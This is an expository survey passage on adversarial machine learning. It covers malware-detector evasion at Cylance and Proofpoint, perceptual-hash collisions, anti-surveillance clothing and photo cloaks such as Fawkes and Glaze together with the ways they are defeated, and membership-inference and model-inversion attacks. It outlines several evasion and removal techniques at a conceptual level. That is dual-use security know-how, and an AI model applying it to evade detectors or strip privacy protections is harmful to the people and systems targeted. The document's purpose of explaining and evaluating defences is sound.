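Two well-documented attacks on commercial security products came from researchers. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network. Skylight had found that the software relied heavily on certain pieces of text, which came from an online game, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Adding this text to a malicious file made it look harmless without changing the malicious code.

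According to Skylight's account in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% and says Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker with two different malicious programs would have had a 75% chance of getting at least one past Cylance, if the results were independent.

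Cylance released a fix on 21 July, three days after the attack became public. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features.

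Skylight found the text by studying how the product worked, and the published accounts do not mention gradients. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) describe the attack as a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. They advise most companies against building robust models but make an exception for antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and study it at home.

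The second attack was on the security company Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into email headers. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the vulnerability, describes how researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained their own copy of the scoring model. They used the copy to work out how to write emails that would get better scores. This was a transfer attack like those Biggio and colleagues described in 2013. The record does not specify whether the researchers used gradients on their copy.

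Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly determine whether an email was blocked, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second detection engine. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the attack shows only that the researchers could influence one part of the system, not how much extra spam would have reached customers.

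The catalogue entries copied by PromptRiskDB classify both attacks as exercises, not as incidents involving criminals. In another case listed by PromptRiskDB, researchers did use gradients to alter malware so that it fooled a substitute model. Most of the altered files also evaded the real antimalware model.

Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient attack on a detector in commercial use, but notes that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the ones that help. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which parts of a file matter most. An attacker with enough attempts may not need them, so a lack of gradient attacks is not evidence that a detector is safe.

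Simple changes can fool image filters too. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found that random noise could mislead pornography filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### False faces and altered scans

Raff and colleagues describe how criminals attacked the face recognition check that a government tax office in China used to approve invoices. The criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes, realistic synthetic video, to imitate a live person's responses. They obtained $77 million through false invoices.

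The fraudsters showed the system a convincing image of the wrong person. Nothing in the account indicates that they computed a perturbation against the recognition model. The image counts as an adversarial example under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake. But training the model to resist small perturbations would probably not have prevented the fraud. Raff and colleagues suggest that people instead register in person and receive a cryptographic key to prove who they are.

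The best-known medical scenario is still hypothetical. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned that people might alter medical images to change a model's diagnosis, perhaps to commit billing fraud. For example, a clinic might alter a scan so that an insurer's software approves payment for an unnecessary treatment.

Raff and colleagues object that an attacker who can secretly alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's record. This is a good objection if the attacker is an outsider who has to break into a hospital's computers, but it is weaker for billing fraud, because the clinic already controls the scan it submits. Even so, a dishonest clinic has simpler options, such as submitting another patient's scan. Raff and colleagues found that hospitals did not yet seem to suffer adversarial attacks, and that criminals mainly targeted them with ransomware, which locks files until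 the victim pays.

### Perceptual hashing and Apple's photo-scanning plan

Online services often need to recognise copies of a known image even after someone has resized or recompressed it. They can do this with a perceptual hash, a short code computed so that images that look similar get similar codes. A cryptographic hash doesn't work because it changes completely if any part of the file changes.

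Apple's version, NeuralHash, works in three steps, which *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes:

1. A neural network turns the image into 128 numbers. Its training brings the numbers for recoloured or resized copies close together.
2. The software multiplies these numbers by a fixed matrix.
3. It converts the result into a code of 96 ones and zeros.

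Other perceptual hashes do not need a neural network. PDQ, which Facebook developed, reduces the image to a small greyscale version and produces a 256-bit code from its patterns of light and dark. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) compares such codes by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2.

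The software reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* used a threshold of 0.325 for PDQ, which allows two codes to differ in up to 83 of their 256 positions. Two random codes would differ in about 128. This threshold gave false matches for 1% of images, so a phone with 5,000 innocent photographs would produce about 50 false matches. A lower threshold would produce fewer but make it easier to avoid a match by altering an image.

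In 2021, Apple announced a plan to use NeuralHash on people's phones to find known images of child sexual abuse. The plan led to a dispute about privacy and security, and Apple abandoned it in 2022.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, reported that NeuralHash was not robust even to attacks that did not use gradients. With gradients, an attacker could avoid a match by making only minor changes to an image. They also warned that someone could alter a harmless image so that its code matched that of a prohibited one. A government or organisation that controlled the scanning system could frame or monitor innocent people by spreading such images on social media, because the system would flag people who had downloaded several of them.

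*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), however, found that NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA (another widely used perceptual hash) were notably robust to black-box evasion. The two studies' disagreement about attacks without gradients may be partly due to how much each allowed the image to change.

The favourable result would not have helped Apple much, because scanning on phones gives attackers access to the model. Researchers had already extracted NeuralHash from a Mac. Black-box results are more relevant to a service that keeps its hash function on its own servers. Struppek and colleagues suggested that a second, private hash on a server could check matches found on phones. That would make it harder to frame people with forced matches, but would not catch images that had avoided a match on the phone.

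### When a robust model is worth its errors

A company that expects few attacks may lose more from a robust model's extra mistakes than it gains in protection. Raff and colleagues give a simple way to compare the two. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every mistake is equally costly, the two models do equally well when

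p · A = z

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This ignores the cost of training it, and assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs.

Real robust models lose much more accuracy than that. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison was 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, so it would be the better choice only if more than 13% of inputs were attacks.

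The answer changes if attacks do much more harm than ordinary mistakes, which Raff and colleagues say may happen in cases such as loan fraud. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then by the same calculation the robust ImageNet model is the better choice once about one input in 650 is an attack. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend that banks, governments and companies that supply models to others take robustness more seriously than most businesses need to.

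### What companies know about attacks

Surveys suggest that many companies cannot make this calculation. The most recent, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 professionals. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Twelve people are too few for a general conclusion, and the researchers recruited some of them at a cybersecurity conference.

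Earlier studies were larger. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) covered 271 people who work with AI, recruited in 2023, and collected information such as who had access to their models and data. That information can show which attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

In a 2021 study of 72 practitioners, almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important. However, 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). Practitioners worried most about data poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks dealt with evasion. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

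None of these surveys gives a rate of attacks on deployed classifiers. The public record consists mainly of researchers' demonstrations, frauds large enough to make the news, and attacks that someone noticed, so it cannot show whether gradient attacks are rare or merely hard to detect, or whether attacks are becoming more common.

Raff and colleagues recommend that companies have experts check a random sample of their own models' decisions. If the experts examine 3,000 random web pages that a phishing detector has let through and find no phishing, the company can be about 95% confident that phishing makes up less than 0.1% of the pages that pass.

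## Patterns and image cloaks that hide people from recognition, 2016–2026

Phishers crop or blur logos so that detectors miss them. People can use similar tricks to stop cameras from recognising them. Here the person altering the input is protecting their own privacy, and the opponent is the company or police force that runs the recognition system.

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, break face recognition into four steps:

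1. Detection finds any faces in the picture.
2. Alignment uses the eyes, nose and mouth to turn each face into a frontal view.
3. Feature extraction converts the face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person.
4. Matching compares the faceprint with those of known people.

A disguise only has to make one of these steps fail. Many cameras also run an object detector that looks for whole people or vehicles. A shirt that hides a body from that detector may do nothing to stop a face recogniser.

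Between 2010 and 2013, the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs that targeted the detection step. The designs worked because the security industry relied on a single face-detection algorithm. The industry abandoned that algorithm between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey now describes the original looks as no longer active.

### Printed glasses and a cardboard patch

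Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked the later steps with a pair of glasses. They used gradients to choose the colours of the frames, much as others later did for stickers on road signs. They then printed the frames on glossy paper and fixed them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image.

When three of the researchers wore their glasses in front of a camera, the recogniser failed to identify each one in at least 80% of that person's images. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. The recogniser identified one male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, but identified another as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. Avoiding recognition for privacy is easier because any wrong identification is enough. But the researchers knew the recogniser's weights and took the pictures indoors under steady light.

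Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide the whole person. They targeted YOLOv2, a widely used object detector that gives each region of a picture a score for containing an object. They computed a square patch that lowered this score and pasted it onto people in test photographs. The detector then found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found about 87% of them, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

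The researchers also printed the patch on cardboard and filmed people holding it at waist height. The printed patch usually hid them, but the researchers gave no success rate for it. They also reported that the patch did not work well on detectors of a very different design. A less cautious press article, *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019), suggested that the work could confuse surveillance cameras.

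Cloth is harder to use than cardboard because it wrinkles as the wearer moves. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* describes how another team allowed for this by modelling how the printed pattern would bend. Their T-shirt evaded detection 63% of the time in ten test videos, but the team gave a figure of 57% when it formally published the work in 2020. Even the higher rate would seldom keep someone hidden from a camera that films them for several seconds, because each frame is another chance to detect them.

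### noRecognition and the wrapped car

The largest recent attempt is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City. He unveiled it at the Def Con security conference in August 2026, after about 31 million tests over a year. According to TechSpot, a reinforcement-learning model generates a pattern and tests it on detection software. If the software still recognises the object underneath, the model adjusts the pattern and tries again.

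Swearingen said that the patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. But he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*) that, while beating one model was "a solved problem" for him, he was still looking for a single pattern that works on many models at once.

*DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026), a summary of the project's research, lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of cameras in commercial use. According to rawveg's *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), Swearingen also took apart the model file from cameras made by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers monitor roads in thousands of American communities. An attacker who has the real model can compute a pattern on it directly, instead of using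 a substitute and risking that the pattern might not transfer.

In simulation, clothing covered in the patterns hid the wearer from the detector taken from the firmware in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The rate was 90% against an ordinary version of the same detector design. The tests involved simulated people that the system had not used to design the patterns. They also included a control, a plain black garment covering the same area. The pattern's own effect is the difference between its rate and the black garment's, so if 61.7% is the figure before this subtraction, the effect is smaller.

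As with a hidden stop sign, one correct detection defeats the pattern. If the chance of staying hidden in one picture is 0.617, the chance of staying hidden in ten independent pictures is 0.617¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The chance is higher for successive pictures that look alike.

In the best-known physical test, Swearingen worked with Donut Media, a motoring video company, to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drive it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reported in mid-August that such patterns could prevent the cameras from detecting vehicles.

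Donut Media's video, released later, showed a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives this sequence:

| State of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
| Body wrapped in the pattern | Still detected, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | Camera did not trigger |

According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. The wrap therefore has to lower that confidence below 75%, but does not have to make the car look like something else.

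The successful run does not show how much the pattern contributed. Wrapping the windows added more of the pattern, but it also covered the glass, which may be one of the features the detector uses to recognise a car. Testing a plain wrap over the same area would separate the two effects, as the black garment did in the simulations. Carscoops does not mention such a test.

Covering the windows also blocked the driver's view, and people could pick out the patterned Yaris at once. Carscoops called it a "wildly impractical proof of concept". *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) called the results promising but noted significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

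By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters without waiting for better evidence. The original goal was $5,000.

Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot train their models on them. This may delay countermeasures, and so may giving each customer a different pattern. But once the hoodies are on sale, a company can buy one and photograph people wearing it. It can also build its own pattern generator. Either method produces images it can use for adversarial training.

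### Clothing on sale, and a shirt that switches on

Bold patterns attract human attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a garment designed to avoid this by normally looking like a plain black T-shirt. It contains small heating units and dyes that change colour when warm. When the wearer switches on the heat, a pattern appears that is meant to mislead both ordinary and infrared cameras. The wearer looks unusual only while the pattern is on, but has to know when they are on camera.

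Simpler products are already on sale, though few have had independent tests. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes an informal test in which the reviewer walked in front of an Imou home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. All the clothing from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from another seller, Yelo Pomelo, prevented the alert. The same garments did not work against a program that detects the pose of a human body. Special glasses did not stop the camera from detecting the reviewer, but they did block face recognition on an iPhone and a Windows computer.

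The glasses result is weak evidence about surveillance systems. A phone compares a face with one stored faceprint and stays locked if the match is uncertain, so anything that obscures the face may prevent unlocking. A surveillance system can search a large database for the closest match and pass a doubtful one to a human.

Cap_able, an Italian label whose most expensive garment cost $770 according to the Mozilla review, tested its clothes on YOLO, an object detector rather than a face recogniser. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that the face-recognition company NtechLab then ran its own software on Cap_able's demonstration video and said it had detected every face. NtechLab has a product to sell, but its claim is plausible because the clothes leave the face uncovered. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* notes that cameras can still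 recognise the wearer when only the face is in the frame.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks most of this clothing is "security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) argues that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a well-tested design may stop working when the recognition software changes.

Petrelli and colleagues ran a more careful test of disguises that need no knowledge of machine learning. They tried 50 of their 120 ideas in the laboratory, and 19 beat the recogniser. They turned these into seven disguises and asked 14 people to walk past cameras in a corridor, a hall and at an access gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so failing to recognise someone there was weak evidence that a disguise worked. The researchers therefore ran the larger trial, with 39 people,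 at the gate.

Petrelli and colleagues repeated their tests between 2021 and 2024 and found that the recognition software improved. They also cite two British police evaluations. In a 2018 trial, only 8 of the 42 matches (19%) were correct, while a 2022 study reported that the system correctly identified 89% of its test subjects. They call this an impressive improvement, but the two percentages measure different things. The 19% is the share of matches that were correct, and the 89% is the share of known people the system found.

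### How Fawkes cloaks a photograph

Face-recognition companies such as Clearview AI built their databases by collecting billions of photographs posted online, which they may keep for years. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed altering photographs before posting them. The system would then learn the wrong faceprint and compare it with later, unaltered pictures, such as one from a street camera. Users compute the alteration, called a cloak, in the same way as an adversarial example, but the method is strictly a form of data poisoning.

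Fawkes chooses photographs of someone who looks very different from the user, then searches for a change δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖, while keeping the visible difference within a limit ρ

Here x is the user's photograph, x_T is the other person's, and Φ is a feature extractor, the network that turns a face into a faceprint. The cloaked photograph still looks like the user to a person, but its faceprint is closer to the other person's.

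Real faceprints contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose Anna's cloaked photographs have a faceprint at (9, 7), and the database also holds Ben's at (3, 2). A street camera takes an ordinary picture of Anna, whose faceprint is (1, 1). That point is 10 units from the faceprint stored under Anna's name but only about 2.2 from Ben's, so the system names Ben.

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, no matter how the opponent trained its model. The success rate stayed above 80% when some uncloaked pictures of the user had also leaked, and it was 100% in their tests of commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

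### Why the cloak fails later

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) found a basic problem with this approach. The user has to choose the cloak before posting the picture, but a company that copies the picture can keep it and try again with any recogniser built later. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many defences after they were published.

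Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, whose designers had reported that it reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition services to below 1%. They tried cloaked pictures on newer feature extractors, including one adapted from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Better models could nullify protection that had worked on older ones, so a company can overcome such tools without knowing that they exist.

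A company that does know about the cloaks can train against them directly:

1. Download the cloaking program, which is free to the public.
2. Run it on a large collection of faces whose identities are known.
3. Train a feature extractor to give the cloaked and uncloaked pictures of each person similar faceprints.
4. Use the new extractor to recompute the faceprints of every picture in the database.

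This is a form of adversarial training. It is far easier here than when a company defends a classifier against an attacker, because the company only has to undo changes that a known program has already made, rather than resist every possible change up to a given size.

In the example, the new extractor might place Anna's unchanged cloaked photographs at (1.5, 1.5). Her picture from the street camera, at (1, 1), is now 0.7 units from her own entry and still 2.2 from Ben's, so the system identifies her.

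Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a recogniser of this kind that resisted the cloaks of both tools. They also showed that a company could train a network to detect cloaked pictures. The company could then discard those pictures and rely on clean ones, or single out people who had tried to hide.

In January 2021, the Fawkes team reported that a change to Microsoft's service had made the cloaks less effective, and they released a stronger version that April. People could use it on new photographs, but it could not protect those that companies had already copied. Posting better-cloaked pictures later does not help much, because a company can still get a good faceprint from the old ones.

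A cloak also becomes less likely to protect its user over time. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone will build a recogniser that defeats a given cloak, the chance that the cloak still works after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A spammer whose message is blocked can write a new one, but someone who has posted a cloaked photograph cannot withdraw copies already made.

Despite this finding, cloaks can still be useful against some opponents. A small company may never retrain its old software, and some users may need protection for only a few months. But users cannot tell which recognisers will process their pictures, and Fawkes offered protection against companies that have the money and motive to improve their models.

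### Glaze and the imitation of artists

The laboratory at the University of Chicago that created Fawkes later applied a similar idea to art. Someone can take an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, train it further on a few of an artist's pictures, and then produce new ones in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool meant to prevent this:

1. Choose a style very different from the artist's own, such as abstract painting for an artist who draws realistic portraits.
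2. Use existing software to make a copy of the artwork in that style.
3. Find a small change to the original that gives it nearly the same features as the copy, as measured by the kind of encoder that image generators use.
4. Post the altered original.

People still see a realistic portrait after Glaze alters it, perhaps with some faint texture, but a generator trained on the altered image should learn to associate the artist's name with abstract painting. Shan and colleagues asked more than 1,000 artists to judge the results. By their measure, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time normally and more than 85% of the time when the imitator took countermeasures.

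Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They found that using a different training script could weaken the protection even if the imitator didn't try to remove it. Their most effective removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges and sharpens images. The program removes the protection along with the noise. The method requires no knowledge of Glaze, and anyone can download the software.

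The researchers then showed people pairs of generated images, one from a model trained on unprotected art and the other from a model trained on protected art that had been cleaned. If the protection no longer had any effect, people would prefer each kind about half the time. With the best cleaning methods, the results were close to that, and the researchers concluded that imitators could easily get round all three tools.

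Noisy upscaling works much like DiffPure, which lost much of its accuracy as a defence for classifiers once attackers took it into account. The same idea works well against Glaze, largely because the artist has to alter the picture before the imitator chooses how to clean it.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) automated the removal. The researchers used the public tools to produce protected versions of ordinary images, then trained a network to identify the added pattern so that LightShed could subtract it. Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, is a more aggressive tool designed to damage models that train on the images it protects. LightShed detected Nightshade-protected images with 99.98% accuracy, and it also worked on images protected by other tools, including Glaze.

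### How the tool makers replied

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in June 2024, with changes meant to resist the attack by Hönig and colleagues. Artists could apply it to new work and to old pictures they still controlled, but not to copies that someone had already downloaded.

The Glaze team warns on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and cites the work of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues as the reason. Shawn Shan, the lead researcher on Fawkes and Glaze, has described the tools for artists as a deterrent. If removing the protection takes extra time and computation, some companies may prefer to ask artists for permission.

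The deterrent argument has some merit when a company copies millions of images without targeting any one artist, because cleaning every image would add to its costs and might damage some unprotected ones. The argument is much weaker when someone wants to imitate one artist. That person may need to clean only about 20 pictures, which takes little time on a single computer. Glaze was designed mainly to prevent this type of imitation.

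The LightShed paper presents its attack as a warning to artists and a reason to build stronger protection, but a stronger tool would still have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

### The disadvantage of moving first

Attackers usually respond to a classifier that is already running, as when a spammer writes a message to get past an existing filter. Someone who posts a cloaked photograph moves first, and whoever runs the recognition system can keep a copy indefinitely and work on defeating the cloak.

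Clothing falls between the two, depending on what the camera keeps:

| Protection | What the user can change later | What the opponent can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern shown to a camera that saves only what it detects | The pattern for the next journey | Improve detection of future journeys |
| Pattern shown to a camera that records everything | The pattern for the next journey | Run a better detector on the old footage |
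| Fawkes | Only pictures that nobody has copied | Train a better recogniser on the copies |
| Glaze | Only artwork that nobody has copied | Clean the copies and train on them |

If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a car that evades detection by a Flock camera leaves no picture to examine later. But many other cameras record continuously. As TechSpot points out, someone wearing a noRecognition pattern still appears in the footage, even if the software does not flag them. The operator can search that footage again after a software update or ask a person to watch it.

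A cloak that fails mainly harms people who posted photographs because they believed it would protect them, and does little harm to those who would have posted the same photographs anyway. A few clear pictures may be enough for a recogniser to identify someone, so people who would otherwise have posted none have the most to lose. Similarly, an artist who would have shown work only in a gallery may put it online because Glaze seems to protect it.

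The risk is more immediate for someone who wears a pattern to a protest. Swearingen has said that his unease about cameras at a protest helped motivate noRecognition. If the pattern fails, software can identify the wearer, and police can pick them out of a crowd more easily. Schneier's main worry was that people would mistakenly rely on such clothing. They would have little warning that it had failed, because people are not notified when a surveillance camera recognises them.

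## What robust models reveal about their training data, 2018–2026

Cloaks and patterned clothing cannot help people whose records a company has already used to train a model. The model may reveal who those people are, and some defences against adversarial examples make this easier.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, but learning that it was in the data can reveal something sensitive. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' physical measurements to predict how they will respond to a drug. Anyone who has a person's measurements and finds that they were in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

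Membership inference came from genetics. As Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) recount in *MemGuard*, Homer and colleagues showed that comparing someone's genome with a database's published averages could reveal whether that person was in the database. Reza Shokri and colleagues applied the idea to machine-learning classifiers in 2017.

### The simplest test

Models usually do better on the records they trained on than on new ones. An attacker can therefore guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly, and "non-member" whenever it is wrong. If half of the candidate records are members, then

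accuracy of the guesses = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Suppose a model classifies 96% of its training records correctly but only 47% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly is right for 96% of the training records and 53% of the new ones. The average is 74.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These accuracies come from the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained, tested on images perturbed by up to 8/255. On unaltered images, the network's accuracy is almost 100% for training images and 87% for new ones, so an attacker who guesses that only correctly classified images were in the training set would be right only about 56% of the time. The attacker does much better by perturbing each image before checking whether the network classifies it correctly.

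### Why robust training makes the leak worse

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences: three forms of adversarial training and three certified defences. Their attacks guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. They measured this confidence on the original image, on a perturbed version and, for certified defences, in the worst case that the proof allowed. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks:

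| Data | Ordinary network | Standard adversarial training | Certified defence that leaked most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 38 people's faces (Yale Face) | 55.85% | 68.83% | 76.05% |
| Pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 57.12% | 64.49% | 52.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | Not tested on the full set |
| Motion readings from phones | 55.36% | 60.13% | Not tested |

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each model. A real attacker would have to estimate that threshold, for example by training similar models.

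Adversarial training makes a network's predictions more stable when its training images are perturbed, but this stability carries over only partly to new images. An attacker can therefore perturb an image and, if the network still classifies it correctly, infer that the network probably trained on it. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every perturbed image, whether or not it trained on the original, so the attacker learns little from this test.

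Two further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues used adversarial versions of only half the CIFAR-10 training images, the best attack was 67.20% accurate, compared with 75.67% when they used adversarial versions of all the images. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255 raised the attack's accuracy from 66.54% to 72.43% and then 75.67%.

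The certified networks for Fashion-MNIST were the exception. They classified fewer than 90% of their training images correctly, so they had not learned those images well enough to respond very differently to new ones. When the researchers trained a certified network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit closely, the best attack reached 78.50%, compared with 71.50% for an ordinary network.

### Can a robust model avoid the leak?

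Song and colleagues left open whether robustness must reduce privacy, but one of their results suggests it need not. They added a training penalty that brought the network's scores for perturbed images closer to its scores for the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the best attack's accuracy from 64.49% to 51.49% and raised robust accuracy from 68.06% to 78.65%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 90.88% to 86.98%, so ordinary users would have seen more errors.

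Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for simple artificial data that adversarial training can either increase or reduce membership leakage, depending on the size of the perturbations and the number of training records. Hayes found the same dependence on CIFAR-10. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reported that narrowing the gap between training and test performance consistently made membership inference attacks less successful.

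Average accuracy can also exaggerate the danger, because in practice far fewer than half of the candidates may be members. Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack that is right about 76% of each group will flag 76 members and 2,376 non-members, so 97% of the people it flags were not in the training data.

Researchers therefore now measure how many training records an attack can identify with very few false positives. The leading attack, LiRA, checks whether a model's confidence in a record looks more like that of models trained with the record or without it, which requires training many models for comparison. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier tests overstated LiRA's power. The attack was much weaker on models trained with standard precautions against overfitting,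 and more of the records it flagged were false positives when few of the tested records came from the training data.

Adversarially trained networks can still leak a good deal by this stricter measure. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) used LiRA on such a network trained on CIFAR-10 and identified 20.29% of its members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Among the 10,000 people in the example, the attack would flag about 20 members and 10 non-members, so about two out of three accusations would be correct. Luo and Li compared only adversarially trained networks, so their results do not show how much of the leak came from adversarial training.

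Luo and Li also proposed reducing this leakage by penalising uneven losses within each batch of training images, because networks tend to memorise unusual records, which also tend to have high losses. This lowered the share of members identified from 20.29% to 12.39% and reduced robust accuracy by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67.23% to 64.65%.

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present software for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They note that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated what determines these side effects. A hospital that wants a robust model therefore has to measure how much its own model reveals about the training data, because published results do not reliably predict it.

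### Recovering faces from a recogniser

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a training record from the model rather than check one they already have. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied attackers who have a face recogniser's weights and a separate image generator. The attacker adjusts the generator's input until the recogniser identifies the generated face as a chosen person. The attack counts as successful if a second recogniser also identifies the face as that person.

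Torp and colleagues argue that robust networks are easier to invert because they rely on features that people can see. To test this, they reversed adversarial training by perturbing each image towards a wrong label and rewarding the network for giving that label. This made the network rely more on fragile features that people can't see. The inversion attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

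Inversion seems to recover what a person generally looks like, whereas membership inference detects a particular record. Memorising individual photographs did not explain the leak. A network that had memorised photographs with randomly assigned names gave very poor reconstructions, and the attack still succeeded 59% of the time on another network that never saw more than 97% of the pixels in its training photographs.

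Weak tests have also misled researchers about privacy. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed a standard attack's loss function and made its initial steps ten times larger. On one face dataset, these changes multiplied the attack's success rates by 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increases against some of the defences with the best reported privacy.

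The choice of second recogniser also mattered. Of the faces reconstructed from one adversarially trained network, an ordinary recogniser identified 43.0% and an adversarially trained one identified 90.1%. Smith and colleagues do not treat either figure as the true rate. But when they used the improved attacks and the adversarially trained recogniser, they could predict leakage fairly well from a model's robust and clean accuracy across 13 kinds of model.

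### MemGuard: adversarial noise that protects records

The tool that an attacker uses for membership inference is often itself a classifier. It takes the target model's confidence scores and labels the record "member" or "non-member", so adversarial examples can fool it too. Jia and colleagues used this in a defence called MemGuard, which alters the scores before users see them:

1. The defender trains a membership classifier to stand in for the attacker's.
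2. For each query, MemGuard looks for a small change to the scores that makes this classifier no better than a coin toss. The change must not alter the predicted label.
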